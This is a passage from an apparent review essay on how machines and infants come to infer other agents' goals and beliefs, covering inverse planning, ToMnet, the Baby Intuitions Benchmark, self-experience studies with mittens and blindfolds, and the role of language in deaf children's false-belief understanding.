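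Say the man could be going to the kettle or the fridge. His path so far is perfectly direct for the kettle but wastes two steps if he wants the fridge. Assume that the probability of a path falls as e^(−cost), where the cost is the number of wasted steps. If both goals were equally likely to begin with, the probability that he wants the kettle is

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135 ≈ 0.88

If he normally goes to the fridge four times as often as to the kettle, the same path gives the kettle only 0.65.

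The calculation also depends on how efficient he is. Models of this kind usually multiply the number of wasted steps by a number β, which is high for people who take the shortest route and 0 for people who wander at random. Suppose the two goals are equally likely at first, and he takes two steps that would be wasted if he were heading for the other goal. The probability that he is heading for the kettle is then 0.98 if β is 2, 0.73 if β is 0.5, and 0.5 if β is 0. Gergely's results fit this well, since an infant who has watched a circle make pointless jumps has reason to give it a low β and should have no particular expectation about what it will do next.

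Liu's result follows from the same reasoning. Suppose that a girl walks six steps to some biscuits when there is an apple two steps away. If she is choosing the best value after subtracting the effort, then

V(biscuits) − 6 > V(apple) − 2

and the biscuits must be worth at least four steps more to her than the apple. Had she taken the apple, the learner would know only that the biscuits were not worth more than four extra steps. She might still prefer them.

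Inverse planning needs very little data, but someone has to supply the list of possible goals and a way to calculate how much effort each one takes to reach. Supplying these is easy on a grid but much harder in a real kitchen.

### A network that learns to predict strangers

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to do without either. They trained a neural network, ToMnet, to watch agents on a grid of 11 by 11 squares and predict what they would do next. It has three parts:

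1. The character net reads recordings of an agent's past episodes and condenses them into a short list of numbers describing that agent.
2. The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, together with the description from the character net.
3. The prediction net combines both with the current scene. It predicts the agent's next move, which object it will end up taking, and which squares it will visit.

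All three train together on many different agents, so the network learns what agents are generally like and how to assess a new one quickly.

In one experiment, each grid held four coloured objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. A fifth of the agents were also penalised heavily for every move, so they usually took the nearest object. Given an example of an agent travelling far to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would choose orange again from anywhere on the grid. Given an example of an agent taking a nearby green object, it predicted only that the agent would take a nearby object again. This is the same inference as with the biscuits and the apple, and the network learned it without being given a formula for effort or value.

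The false-belief test used agents that saw only the 5 by 5 squares around them. Each had to visit a star before taking its favourite object, and when it reached the star there was a 10% chance that the other objects would swap places. An agent that could see the swap stopped heading back to where its favourite had been, while one too far away to see it carried on to the old place, as Sally goes back to her basket. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet the model predicted that distant swaps would hardly affect what the agent did next. It did so even when its training had contained no swaps.

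This is impressive, but a simpler rule could explain much of it. On these grids, an agent sees everything within two squares and nothing further away, so the events it sees are always the nearby ones. A network that had learned only that nearby squares matter most to an agent's next move would make similar predictions. ToMnet's errors fit this explanation, because it predicted that the effect of swaps would decline gradually with distance rather than drop sharply at the edge of the agent's view. However, when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents with different fields of view, its predictions varied with how far each agent could see, which it had to infer from past behaviour. Grids with curtains and windows would help test the simpler explanation, because what an agent sees would no longer depend only on distance.

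Another version of ToMnet also predicted what agents believed about the objects' locations. This required labels, so Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report their beliefs. They accept that the method will probably not scale, because people don't broadcast their beliefs and nobody can predict another person's beliefs about everything.

Aru and Vicente objected that ToMnet observes everything and never acts, and Rabinowitz and colleagues list both limitations as future work. A child who sees her mother walk confidently to a closed cupboard can infer that the biscuits are inside. ToMnet never had to learn from a better-informed agent in this way, because it always has at least as much information as the agent it watches. It also never acts on its predictions, and a prediction is only useful to an agent that can use it to make a better choice.

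Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, add that nobody had compared ToMnet's predictions with those of human observers. They built a model observer that stores the paths it has watched as memories and gives more weight to recent or frequent ones. Its predictions of other agents' goals and next steps agreed well with those of people who did the same task, and it could also predict actions based on false beliefs. A general-purpose memory may therefore be enough to predict agents' goals on a small grid.

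### Infants and machines on the same test

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark allows models to be compared directly with infants. Gandhi and colleagues turned experiments like Woodward's and Gergely's into short silent films of simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and one test trial with either an expected or an unexpected ending. A model's surprise is its largest prediction error during the test trial. It gets a pair of endings right if its surprise is higher for the unexpected one, so guessing gives 50%. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the familiarisation trials, so a model that only matches images will tend to get the pair wrong.

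Models can first train on 28,000 background episodes, which contain the elements of the tests but never combine them as the tests do. For example, an agent crosses the grid to a single object in some episodes and chooses between two objects right beside it in others. In the test, the agent has to choose between two objects and cross the grid to reach one.

There are five tasks. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues split the efficiency task in two and gave all six to 11-month-olds, with 47 to 49 infants per task (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). The table compares the infants with three neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested. Two of the networks predict the agent's next action, and the third predicts the next frame of the film. The last column gives results for a Bayesian model by Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark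 with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022).

| What should surprise the viewer | 11-month-olds | Neural networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the objects swap places, the agent goes to the old place and not the old object | Surprised | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| The familiar agent, and not a new one, goes for the other object | No clear difference | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| The agent goes for the other object although nothing blocks its favourite | No clear difference | 74–82% | 99.7% |
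| An efficient agent takes a needless detour | Surprised | 93–100% | 95–97% |
| A detour by an efficient agent, more than one by an agent that always made them | No clear difference | 50–74% | 96.6% |
| The agent fetches a key that it does not need | No clear difference | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The networks predicted short paths well but preferences poorly. Two of them mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen eight times before. The third scored 26% on the first task, well below chance, because it had learned the agent's preferred place instead of its preferred object. The higher scores in the last row are also misleading. All three networks did well without a barrier because they predicted that agents go straight to objects, but they scored only 47–63% when they had to recognise that a barrier sometimes makes the key necessary.

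Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model uses inverse planning to estimate each agent's preferences and efficiency as it observes them. A simplified version of the preference estimate starts with one imaginary visit to each of two objects. After the agent makes eight real visits to the blue object, the probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability starts at 50% again. If walls close off the blue object, the model assigns all the probability to the other one. The model rates a test trial as surprising if its estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency changes sharply during the trial, or if it cannot explain a movement at all.

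The designers gave the model most of the knowledge it relies on, including what the objects are, how agents move, how much effort each move takes, and that a key opens a lock. It also received the positions of everything on the grid instead of the films, although a variant that extracted these positions from 3D scenes did about as well. The model's success shows that a concept of goals, preferences and efficiency is enough to pass the benchmark, but not how a learner could acquire that concept.

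The model also does much better on the benchmark than infants do. Infants showed the expected surprise in only two of the six tasks, and the result on the first of these was barely significant (p = 0.049), though an earlier experiment with 24 infants had found the same effect. The failures may have mundane causes. In the task with a new agent, for instance, infants tended to look longer at the newcomer, perhaps because they had never seen it before. An earlier version of the paper reports that the 21 infants who had grown bored during the familiarisation trials of the key task did look longer when the agent fetched the key needlessly, while the other 27 tended to show the opposite pattern. That analysis was post hoc, so it is only suggestive.

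A network can therefore score high without resembling an infant. Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise across the six tasks differed from the infants' pattern. The differences ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while a hypothetical model that showed no surprise on any task would have differed by only 0.14. This counts against the networks, but it also shows how small the infants' own preferences were.

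In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a film to any other, matched infants more closely than earlier networks had, although its errors still revealed problems. Li and colleagues report that it scored 82.1% on the preference task and 89.8% on the task with the blocked favourite. Li and colleagues' own transformer, which learned only by predicting the next frame, also clearly beat the three older networks on these tasks. It did less well on eight new tasks they added, which cover helping, hindering, imitation, false beliefs, and the difference between a shape that moves by itself and one that is pushed.

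*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites the older networks' tendency to predict places instead of objects as a reason to build infants' understanding into AI. The transformers weaken that argument, because their better architecture removed much of this tendency. All of these networks were small and trained on little except shapes on grids, so their scores, from 2021 to 2024, are poor evidence of how the large models of 2026 would do with the same films.

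### Choosing a source of goal labels

Designers can get goal labels for training an agent from how actions end, from inside a simulator, or from the observed agent's next move. Next moves are the easiest to collect, because every recording contains them and nobody has to decide where an action ends. They were also enough in Rabinowitz and colleagues' simple grids, where a ToMnet trained only on next moves still grouped agents by favourite object in its internal representations.

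Yet two of the networks that failed the benchmark's preference task had also trained on next moves. Differences between the tests may explain this. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on new agents in the same kinds of scene as in training, while the benchmark deliberately changes the scenes. Next moves also carry little information about goals when the goals are far away. If the kettle stands beside the toaster, ten steps from the door, the man's first nine steps are the same whichever he wants, so a learner can predict nine of his ten moves correctly while ignoring what he usually wants. If it has to predict which object he will reach, it must choose between the kettle and the toaster from the first step, and only his past behaviour can help.

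A simulator can provide the goal at every step, including for attempts that fail. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses such labels in Overcooked to help an agent work with unfamiliar partners without further training. The method groups training partners with similar habits and trains a specialist teammate for each group. During play, it compares a general prediction of the partner's intentions with each group's prediction and uses the specialist for the best-fitting group. With held-out partners, it did at least as well as a single generalist teammate in six of seven kitchens when agents had a full view, and in all seven when they had a partial view.

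The same work tested how much the choice of labels matters by comparing the standard set of 44 intentions with coarser sets of 11 and 6, and with a set of the six basic actions, such as moving left. All four sets did about equally well on average. Intentions did slightly better than basic actions, and detailed intentions slightly better than coarse ones, but the error bars cover only variation between evaluation runs, so retraining the agents might change the order. Each intention is a particular use of the button for picking up, placing or delivering things, so a learner could have labelled the intentions itself by waiting to see what the partner did next.

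Endings are therefore a good default, and simulator labels can be used to check how much is lost. To test whether predicting endings helps with mindreading, the designer could let the rival in the food contest walk around and choose between two foods. One group of agents would also predict which food the rival will eat, a second its next move, and a third where a rolling ball will stop. A fourth group with no added prediction is needed because linear probes have already found some information about partners' destinations in agents trained on reward alone. The test would use rivals with new preferences and put the foods in new places.

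### When the label is wrong

The same action can serve different goals. A man who opens the fridge may want milk, be checking whether there is any, or be putting the butter away. One goal can also be a step toward another. In the benchmark's lock-and-key task, the agent takes a key, opens a lock and then goes to an object. A learner that treats the first thing the agent touches as its goal will wrongly predict that the agent will still go to the key once the barrier is gone. More recordings help only if they include cases where the possible goals lead to different actions, such as a day when the milk is on the table.

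Mistakes are worse, because they look like preferences. Take the woman whose husband has moved her keys from the hall table to the kitchen. She comes downstairs in her coat and walks to the table, where there happens to be a pair of gloves. Suppose that someone about to go out wants keys 90% of the time and gloves 10%, and that going to the table wastes six steps for a person who knows that the keys are in the kitchen. A learner that assumes everyone knows where everything is will calculate

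P(keys) = 0.9e⁻⁶ / (0.9e⁻⁶ + 0.1) ≈ 0.02

and conclude that she almost certainly wants the gloves. If it allows a 50% chance that she believes the keys are still on the table, the answer changes completely:

P(keys) = 0.9(0.5 + 0.5e⁻⁶) / (0.9(0.5 + 0.5e⁻⁶) + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

Waiting for the ending might not help the first learner either. If the person it is watching finds no keys and picks up the gloves because they are there, the ending seems to confirm its mistaken guess that she wanted the gloves.

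An agent can become very good at inferring goals without learning anything about beliefs if the agents it watches never have false beliefs. This is the case in the original benchmark, where the viewer has to assume that agents can see the whole grid. Infants seem to have assumed this too, since they expected agents to take efficient routes to objects behind barriers. Gandhi and colleagues say that the benchmark tests intentions, and they leave perception and belief for later work.

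Li and colleagues' newer tasks include a pair about belief. An agent always finds its goal object in the same one of two rooms. Then a second agent moves the object to the other room, either while the first is away (the false-belief version) or while it is watching. A model that always predicts the agent will return to its usual room passes only the false-belief version, while one that always predicts it will go to the object passes only the other. Only a model that takes account of what the agent saw can pass both, so either score alone is weak evidence of that ability. The pairing is also useful in training, because if some agents miss the move and others see it, the endings show the learner that two agents with the same goal can go to different rooms.

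## Using the agent's own experience to interpret others

Recordings of other agents show where they went and what they picked up, but not what they saw or believed. A learner has all of this information about itself. When a household robot opens the cupboard where it last saw a cup, it has access to its goal (the cup), what it could see (a closed door), its belief (the cup is inside) and its action. Each search gives it another labelled example of how mental states produce behaviour.

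Examples from an agent's own experience help it interpret other agents only if those agents work in roughly the same way. Infants seem to assume this similarity in at least some experiments, and designers have built the same assumption into robots.

### Velcro mittens

Three-month-olds often see people pick things up but can't yet do it themselves. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave some of them the experience early, with Velcro mittens that stuck to toys. According to *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), half of the infants played with the mittens for 200 seconds before taking Woodward's test with the swapped toys, and the other half played afterwards. Only the infants who had played first looked longer when the adult's hand reached for a new toy.

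Van den Berg and Gredebäck's review covers 17 later studies. It counts six independent samples, including the original one, in which training affected how infants perceived other people's actions. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when the toys in the test differed from those in training. Infants also have some of this understanding without training. Shari Liu's team found that untrained infants can tell an efficient reach from a wasteful one, although training made the effect larger.

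It is less clear that infants have to do the reaching themselves. *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* (Meltzoff and Brooks, 2008) describes an experiment in which Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie showed infants a Velcro-tipped rod touching and lifting toys. Watching the rod had the same basic effect as wearing the mittens. But two studies in the review compared trained infants with infants who had only watched, and found the effect in the trained ones. If watching works as well, designers can train an agent on recordings of other agents.

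The evidence is weaker for the separate claim that the mittens also teach infants to reach. In the first mittens study, infants who had trained for two weeks made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained infants. A later study found a larger gain, but its mittens group already reached about twice as much as the comparison group before training. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) assigned 96 three-month-olds in Uppsala to two weeks of mittens, two weeks of watching a parent move toys, or no training. Total reaches rose in all three groups because the infants were two weeks older: from 83 to 124 with the mittens, from 74 to 114 with watching, and from 84 to 133 with no training.

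This result isn't evidence against the effect on perception, which the Swedish team tested but left for a later report. An infant wearing the mittens experiences reaching for a toy and getting it, whether or not its bare-handed reaching improves afterwards. But the evidence for the effect on perception comes from looking times and one study of brain responses, so that effect needs a preregistered test too.

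### Blindfolds

The infants in mittens may have learned only what a hand touching a toy looks like, since their own hands look much like an adult's. Meltzoff and Brooks avoided this problem by studying sight. An infant wearing a blindfold sees only darkness, which looks nothing like an adult wearing one.

In their first experiment, 12-month-olds played a game in which an experimenter held a black cloth between them and a toy. For some the cloth was opaque, and for others it had a window. A third group only handled the cloth on a table. The experimenter then covered her eyes with an opaque cloth and turned four times, each time towards one of two objects. The second experiment used 18-month-olds and replaced the windowed cloth with a trick cloth that looked opaque but was see-through close up. The table shows how much the infants followed her turns, on the scale from −4 to +4 that Brooks and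 Meltzoff had used for closed eyes.

| Infant's own experience | 12-month-olds (96 infants) | 18-month-olds (72 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| The cloth blocked the view | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The infant could see through the cloth | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| The cloth lay on the table | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Without training, 12-month-olds tend to follow a blindfolded adult's head turns as if she could see, but they stopped doing so after a few minutes' experience behind the opaque cloth. Infants of 18 months normally don't follow her, but they did after experience with the see-through trick cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks suggest that everyday experience works in the same way, and that infants understand closed eyes earlier than blindfolds because they have been closing their own eyes all their lives.

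The infants who had played with the trick cloth wrongly inferred that the adult could see. Their inference was sensible, because they had no way of knowing that the adult was wearing the opaque cloth, but they had projected their own experience onto someone in a different situation.

### Why a behaviour rule should fail

The design, known as the goggles test, comes from *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998). It answers the behaviour-rule objection by removing the observations a learner would need to form such a rule. A learner can pick up a rule like "people in black blindfolds don't find things" only by watching people in black blindfolds. If neither group has seen anyone wearing one, and both watch the same scene, then a difference between the groups must come from what each experienced while wearing the blindfold.

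Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate and colleagues combined this with a false-belief test in 2011. Eighteen-month-olds tried on an opaque or a trick blindfold, then watched a film in which an actor put on a similar one while a puppet took a toy out of a box and carried it away. Of the 18 infants who had tried the opaque blindfold, 14 looked first to the window above the box where the actor had last seen the toy, compared with 6 of the 18 who had tried the trick one. Both groups saw the same film, so a habit of looking at the toy's last location can't explain the difference. But the groups were small, and the test relied on anticipatory looking, a method that later failed to elicit reliable predictions in Copenhagen and Budapest. Senju's team also accepted that the infants might have linked seeing directly to action, without any idea of belief.

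Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans experience of a barrier that was either opaque or see-through at close range. The apes then watched a film of a man hiding behind such a barrier while someone in an ape costume moved an object from one box to another and then took it away. This is the harder version of the test, in which looking at the object's last location gives the wrong answer. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier spent more of their time looking at the first box than apes that had experienced the see-through one (p = 0.033). This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because the two groups' first looks did not differ and only 30 apes contributed to the comparison of looking times. In earlier studies, chimpanzees did not use their experience of masks or visors when begging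 from people or following their gaze, but did use their experience of a screen when stealing a competitor's food.

Heyes herself noted that the infant results could have other explanations. Infants who knew the trick blindfold might have been less distracted by it and so more likely to notice the toy leaving. They might also have recognised the cloth from home, or picked up differences in how the experimenter behaved during the game. Kano and colleagues tested for distraction by measuring where the apes looked during the film, and found no difference between the groups. They addressed the other two explanations by using unfamiliar materials and having the same person perform the same actions in both conditions.

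A harder objection to answer is that the infant may be applying a behaviour rule learned from its own behaviour. An infant behind an opaque cloth learns that it can't see the toy, but also that it can't find or follow it. From this second lesson, it could expect an adult with the cloth over their eyes to lose track of things. Meltzoff and Brooks offer a similar reading, in which infants learn that a barrier between a viewer and an object prevents seeing, without imagining anyone's inner experience. The objection hardly matters for an artificial agent, because an agent that learns about a barrier from its own experience and applies the lesson correctly to new partners has a useful part of level 1 perspective-taking.

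Adults do not always use their own experience to interpret what others believe. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* (Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann, 2023) tested 234 adults with films of a woman wearing a transparent or opaque blindfold. When participants only had to spot an object, her belief about its location made no difference to their speed. When they had to spot which box she reached into, her belief affected their speed at first. In the laboratory, where participants had tried on the blindfolds, they initially responded faster if she reached for the box where she wrongly believed the object to be (639 milliseconds against 698). Over the whole session that advantage disappeared, as their own knowledge of the object's location interfered.

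### Robots that learn from watching themselves

*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that took a version of Senju's test. In 160 training trials, the robot saw an object and was then asked where the object was, sometimes with a blindfold in front of its camera and sometimes after turning away. These trials taught it when it could and couldn't see. Another 50 trials taught it that hidden objects stay where they are. It then watched a second robot with a blindfold over its face while a toy ladybird moved from one box to another. When asked where the second robot thought the ladybird was, it pointed to the old box if its own blindfold had been opaque and to the new box if it had been transparent. It was right in all 20 repetitions.

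The designers did the hardest part by writing code that gives the robot the same input when a blindfold covers most of its own view as when one covers the other robot's face. Whatever the robot learned about itself therefore applied automatically to the other robot. The infants had to make that link themselves. Disabling the connections that suppress the robot's own view of events was more instructive, because the robot then gave its own belief as the other robot's, as a three-year-old does in the Sally-Anne task.

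*Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2022) used an agent's own beliefs as labels on a larger scale, in simulation. The agent searches an 11 by 11 grid for a target but can see objects only within the 5 by 5 squares around it. As it searches, it keeps a probability that the target is in each square, and these probabilities are its belief. A separate network is given an outside view of the agent's last few steps, the target and three identical distractors. It must identify which of the four objects the agent is looking for, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. One version of the network also learns to predict the agent's belief.

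With 750 recorded searches, predicting beliefs raised accuracy from 67.6% to 69.5%. The benefit was larger where beliefs matter most, when the target was still out of the agent's sight and all three distractors were in view. In these cases, accuracy rose from 51% to 58% with 450 searches, but with 9,000 searches the version without belief labels did slightly better (63% against 62%). With only 150 searches, belief labels seemed to hurt overall accuracy. They were most useful in between, when the network had enough examples to learn from but too few to work out the effect of beliefs on its own.

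Bianco and Ognibene then had the same networks watch agents that planned less carefully and took up to four times as long to find the target.

| Agent under observation | Recorded searches in training | Accuracy without belief labels | Accuracy with belief labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans like the observer | 750 | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Plans like the observer | 3,600 | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| Plans much less carefully | 750 | 65.0% | 65.8% |
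| Plans much less carefully | 3,600 | 68.6% | 68.5% |

They conclude that the benefit carries over to different agents. This holds for the smaller training set, although the gain shrinks by more than half. With the larger set, the gain is no longer statistically reliable for any of the three weaker planners they tried.

Their agent could supply its beliefs because its planner stores them as explicit probabilities. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't store beliefs this way, but the designer can train it to report where it thinks the food is, using the true location as the label. If someone moves the food while the agent is away, its best guess will be the old location. This gives the observer network an example of a false belief and the behaviour that follows from it.

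### Running one's own policy for someone else

In 2018 Roberta Raileanu and colleagues proposed a more direct method, Self Other-Modeling, which needs no separate observer network. An agent's policy chooses its actions, given the situation and a goal. To interpret a partner, the agent runs its own policy from the partner's position and adjusts its guess about the partner's goal until the policy would be likely to choose the moves the partner actually made. In its simplest form, this method is inverse planning with the agent's own policy in place of the planner.

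In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each is assigned a colour that the other doesn't know, and together they do best by collecting both of their colours and leaving the third. Agents that estimated each other's goals from their own experience learned better policies in both cooperative and competitive games. But both players could make the same moves, so each was a good model of the other.

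Bodies are often different. Suppose that a wheeled robot can't climb a step. The kettle is beyond the step, and the fridge is on the near side of it. If the robot wanted the kettle, it would head for a ramp 90% of the time and towards the step 10% of the time. If it wanted the fridge, it would head towards the step 90% of the time. It sees a man walk towards the step. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, its own policy gives

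P(kettle) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

The man can climb steps, so he would take this route to either one, and the correct probability for each is 0.5. The robot's confidence is unjustified, and watching him continue in the same direction will make it even more confident.

Differences in knowledge cause a subtler problem. To predict where the woman with the missing keys will go, the robot has to run its policy on what she has seen, leaving out the moment when her husband moved the keys. The method therefore helps only if the robot already knows what she could see. A network trained on the agent's own history can learn part of this, because that history includes times when something blocked the agent's view.

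An agent can also lack its partner's goal. If its only goal has ever been to get food, it will interpret everything its partner does, including walking to the window, as an attempt to get food.

### Testing for projection

An agent tested with partners like itself will do well whether it is mindreading or projecting. To tell the two apart, the designer needs held-out partners that each differ from the agent in one respect, such as what they can see, know, want or do, and scenes in which that difference changes the correct prediction. The partners should differ in both directions, because an agent that has learned to assume that everyone else sees less than it does would pass with a partner that sees less and fail with one that sees more.

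The kind of mistake an agent makes is as informative as the number. Suppose that a partner chooses among four foods and the agent predicts wrongly in 30 of 100 trials. If its mistakes were random, it would predict each of the three wrong foods about 10 times. If 27 of the 30 wrong predictions are for the food the agent would have chosen itself, it is projecting its own preference onto the partner. Switching partners halfway through is also useful, because an agent may attribute one partner's mental states to the next. Burnside and colleagues found that 16-month-olds did this with both true and false beliefs, although infants already treat goals and preferences as specific to each person at nine months.

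The goggles test can also be run on artificial agents. One copy of the agent learns that it can see through red curtains, another learns that it can't, and both then meet a partner behind a red curtain. A third copy should get the same number of labelled examples from recordings of other agents, as the counterpart to Biro and Leslie's rod. If it does equally well, the agent's own experience is a convenient source of labels but has no advantage over observing others.

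The designer can then let the partner contradict the agent's experience. Suppose the agent found the curtain opaque and is 90% sure that its partner can't see through it. Someone moves the food on the far side of the curtain, and the partner goes straight to the new place. If a partner that can see through the curtain does this 90% of the time and one that can't does it 30% of the time, each time the partner succeeds triples the odds that it can see through. After two successes the agent should be undecided, and after four it should be 90% sure that its partner can see through the curtain. An agent that only projects its own experience onto its partner will remain 90% sure that the partner can't.

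## Training on language about minds, then rewarding correct answers

A partner can show that she sees through the curtain by walking straight to the moved food, or she can say so. People often tell children what they see, want and think. This talk names beliefs, which a glance or a reach cannot do, and engineers can collect it as text in enormous quantities.

### Children who get language late

Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent signers. These children can play with their families and watch them, but they miss much of the conversation about things that are out of sight, including thoughts. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews three decades of research on how this affects children's reasoning about mental states. In the first study, Peterson and Siegal gave two versions of the Sally-Anne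 task to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. 35% passed both, whereas most hearing children pass at four or five. The two children with deaf, signing parents did well, so Peterson and Siegal ran a larger comparison with three false-belief tests.

| Group | Children | Average age | Tests passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, from hearing families, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
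| Deaf, with another deaf signer at home | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf with some hearing, using speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

Teachers rated the current language skills of the three deaf groups about equally, so the late signers' trouble was probably not just with understanding the questions. Tests that use few words support this. *Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal) used pictures of thoughts with 139 participants in two studies, and late signers still did worse after accounting for grammar, spatial ability and self-control.

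An early start may not be enough either. Meristo and Surian describe a study of deaf children of deaf parents in Estonian and Swedish schools. Those whose schools taught in sign language as well as speech scored 82% on a set of mindreading tests, the same as hearing children. Those whose schools relied on speech and lip-reading scored 56%, about the same as late signers. The groups had only 11 and 13 children, who weren't randomly assigned to schools, but the difference suggests that children need to keep having conversations they can follow.

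Deaf children whose parents cannot sign may also share attention with their families less easily and be taught less, though, and comparing groups of children cannot separate these effects from the effect of missing language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas provide better evidence in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), because they followed the same signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. Many of the older signers, who had at first failed the false-belief test, had learned signs for mental states by the second visit, apparently from younger signers, and now passed (Tager-Flusberg, *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, 2011). They had already lived among other people for decades, so two more years of ordinary company are unlikely to explain the change.

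Tager-Flusberg calls this a conclusive demonstration that language has a causal role. That is a little too strong, because the signers who learned the new signs may also have spent more time with the younger group in other ways. A later experiment by Gagne and Coppola (2017), *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, also complicates the claim. It used a test that needs almost no language. Each participant first fell for a trick, such as choosing the plate with the most biscuits and finding that they were ceramic, or opening a matchbox and finding a key. The participant then earned money by predicting what a newcomer would choose.

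| Participants | Predicted that the newcomer would fall for the biscuits | Predicted that the newcomer would fall for the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf adults with no conventional language | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Older signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The adults in the first row are homesigners, who communicate with their families through gestures they have invented. Their systematic mistake was to predict that the newcomer would act on what the homesigners knew, for example by matching the matchbox with a padlock. But the results for the Spanish speakers, who had heard a full language since birth, show that language does not guarantee success on this test. Schooling may also help, or the test may be harder than it looks.

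The homesigners did as well as the other groups at saying what another person sees (level 1) and how it looks to them (level 2). Four people is a very small sample, but Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) drew the same distinction in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*. If the distinction holds, a designer can expect an agent to learn about lines of sight from acting and watching, and can use language mainly to teach it about beliefs.

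### Talk at home, and lessons

Hearing children also differ in how much talk about minds they hear. Researchers measure this by recording parents with their children and counting words such as "think", "want" and "upset". In *Let's talk* (2019), Devine and Hughes report results from their earlier meta-analysis, *Family correlates of false belief understanding in early childhood* (2018), which covered 93 studies of several family characteristics. The correlation between parents' talk about mental states and children's understanding of false beliefs was 0.21, and 0.29 where researchers tested the children later. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the differences between children. The link remained after allowing for the children's verbal ability.

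Parents who are good at mindreading might both talk about minds more and pass the ability on to their children, so Devine and Hughes tested the parents too. They followed 117 preschoolers for about 13 months and found that parents' mindreading ability was only weakly related to how much they talked about minds. The talk predicted the children's later scores, but parents' tendency to describe their child in terms of thoughts and feelings did not. This makes inheritance a less likely explanation for the link between parents' talk and children's scores. Children may also influence the talk, since a child who asks a lot of questions about people will hear more answers about them.

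Training studies can rule that out, because the experimenter decides which children are trained. Across 45 experiments with 1,529 children, who were just over five on average, training improved mindreading scores by 0.75 standard deviations more than control activities did. The average trained child would do better than about 77% of untrained children. An analysis of randomised trials estimated the effect at 2.51 standard deviations for children aged three to five, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 4.53.

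Teaching works, but the pooled effect does not show how much talk contributes, because the programmes differ in content. Some of the effect may also come from practice with the test. A child who has spent several lessons on stories about moved objects will find another such story easier, whether or not she has become better at understanding other people's mistakes in everyday life. This problem is more serious for researchers who train language models.

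### Can there be false belief without language?

If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, that understanding cannot require language. *False belief understanding in deaf children* cites looking experiments as evidence that children between 6 and 24 months understand false beliefs. The failed replications make that evidence weaker than it once seemed.

Meristo's team ran a looking experiment whose results seem to favour a role for language even at this age. Ten hearing toddlers and ten with hearing loss, all about two years old, watched a film of a cat chasing a mouse through a forked tunnel. When the cat knew where the mouse was, eight of the ten in each group looked first at the correct exit. When the cat had a false belief, all ten hearing toddlers looked first at the correct exit, and none of the ten with hearing loss did. The toddlers did not have to understand any words,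 so on the face of it early conversation affects the understanding of beliefs itself.

The result is neat enough to raise doubts, though. The toddlers in ManyBabies 2, who watched a similar film, did not even show the expected difference between knowledge and ignorance. Meristo and Surian themselves warn about failed replications. The argument that language is not required and this reply to it both depend heavily on a method that may not work.

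A more modest view is that people can have some grasp of false beliefs without language but need language to reason with it. Tager-Flusberg suspected that the older Nicaraguan signers would have passed an eye-tracking test even before they learned the new signs, but nobody had given them one. The distinction matters to psychologists, but a designer would still need to help an agent that has information about beliefs and cannot use it.

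Language could help through its grammar. "She thinks that the keys are on the table" can be true when the keys are in the kitchen. Such a sentence lets a child keep a false statement in mind by attributing it to a person. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies of language-delayed deaf children in which both vocabulary and understanding of such sentences predicted success on false-belief tests, even those that used as few words as possible.

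### What predicting text supplies

A language model gets this kind of sentence in bulk. It learns by predicting the next word, and its error on a passage is

−Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

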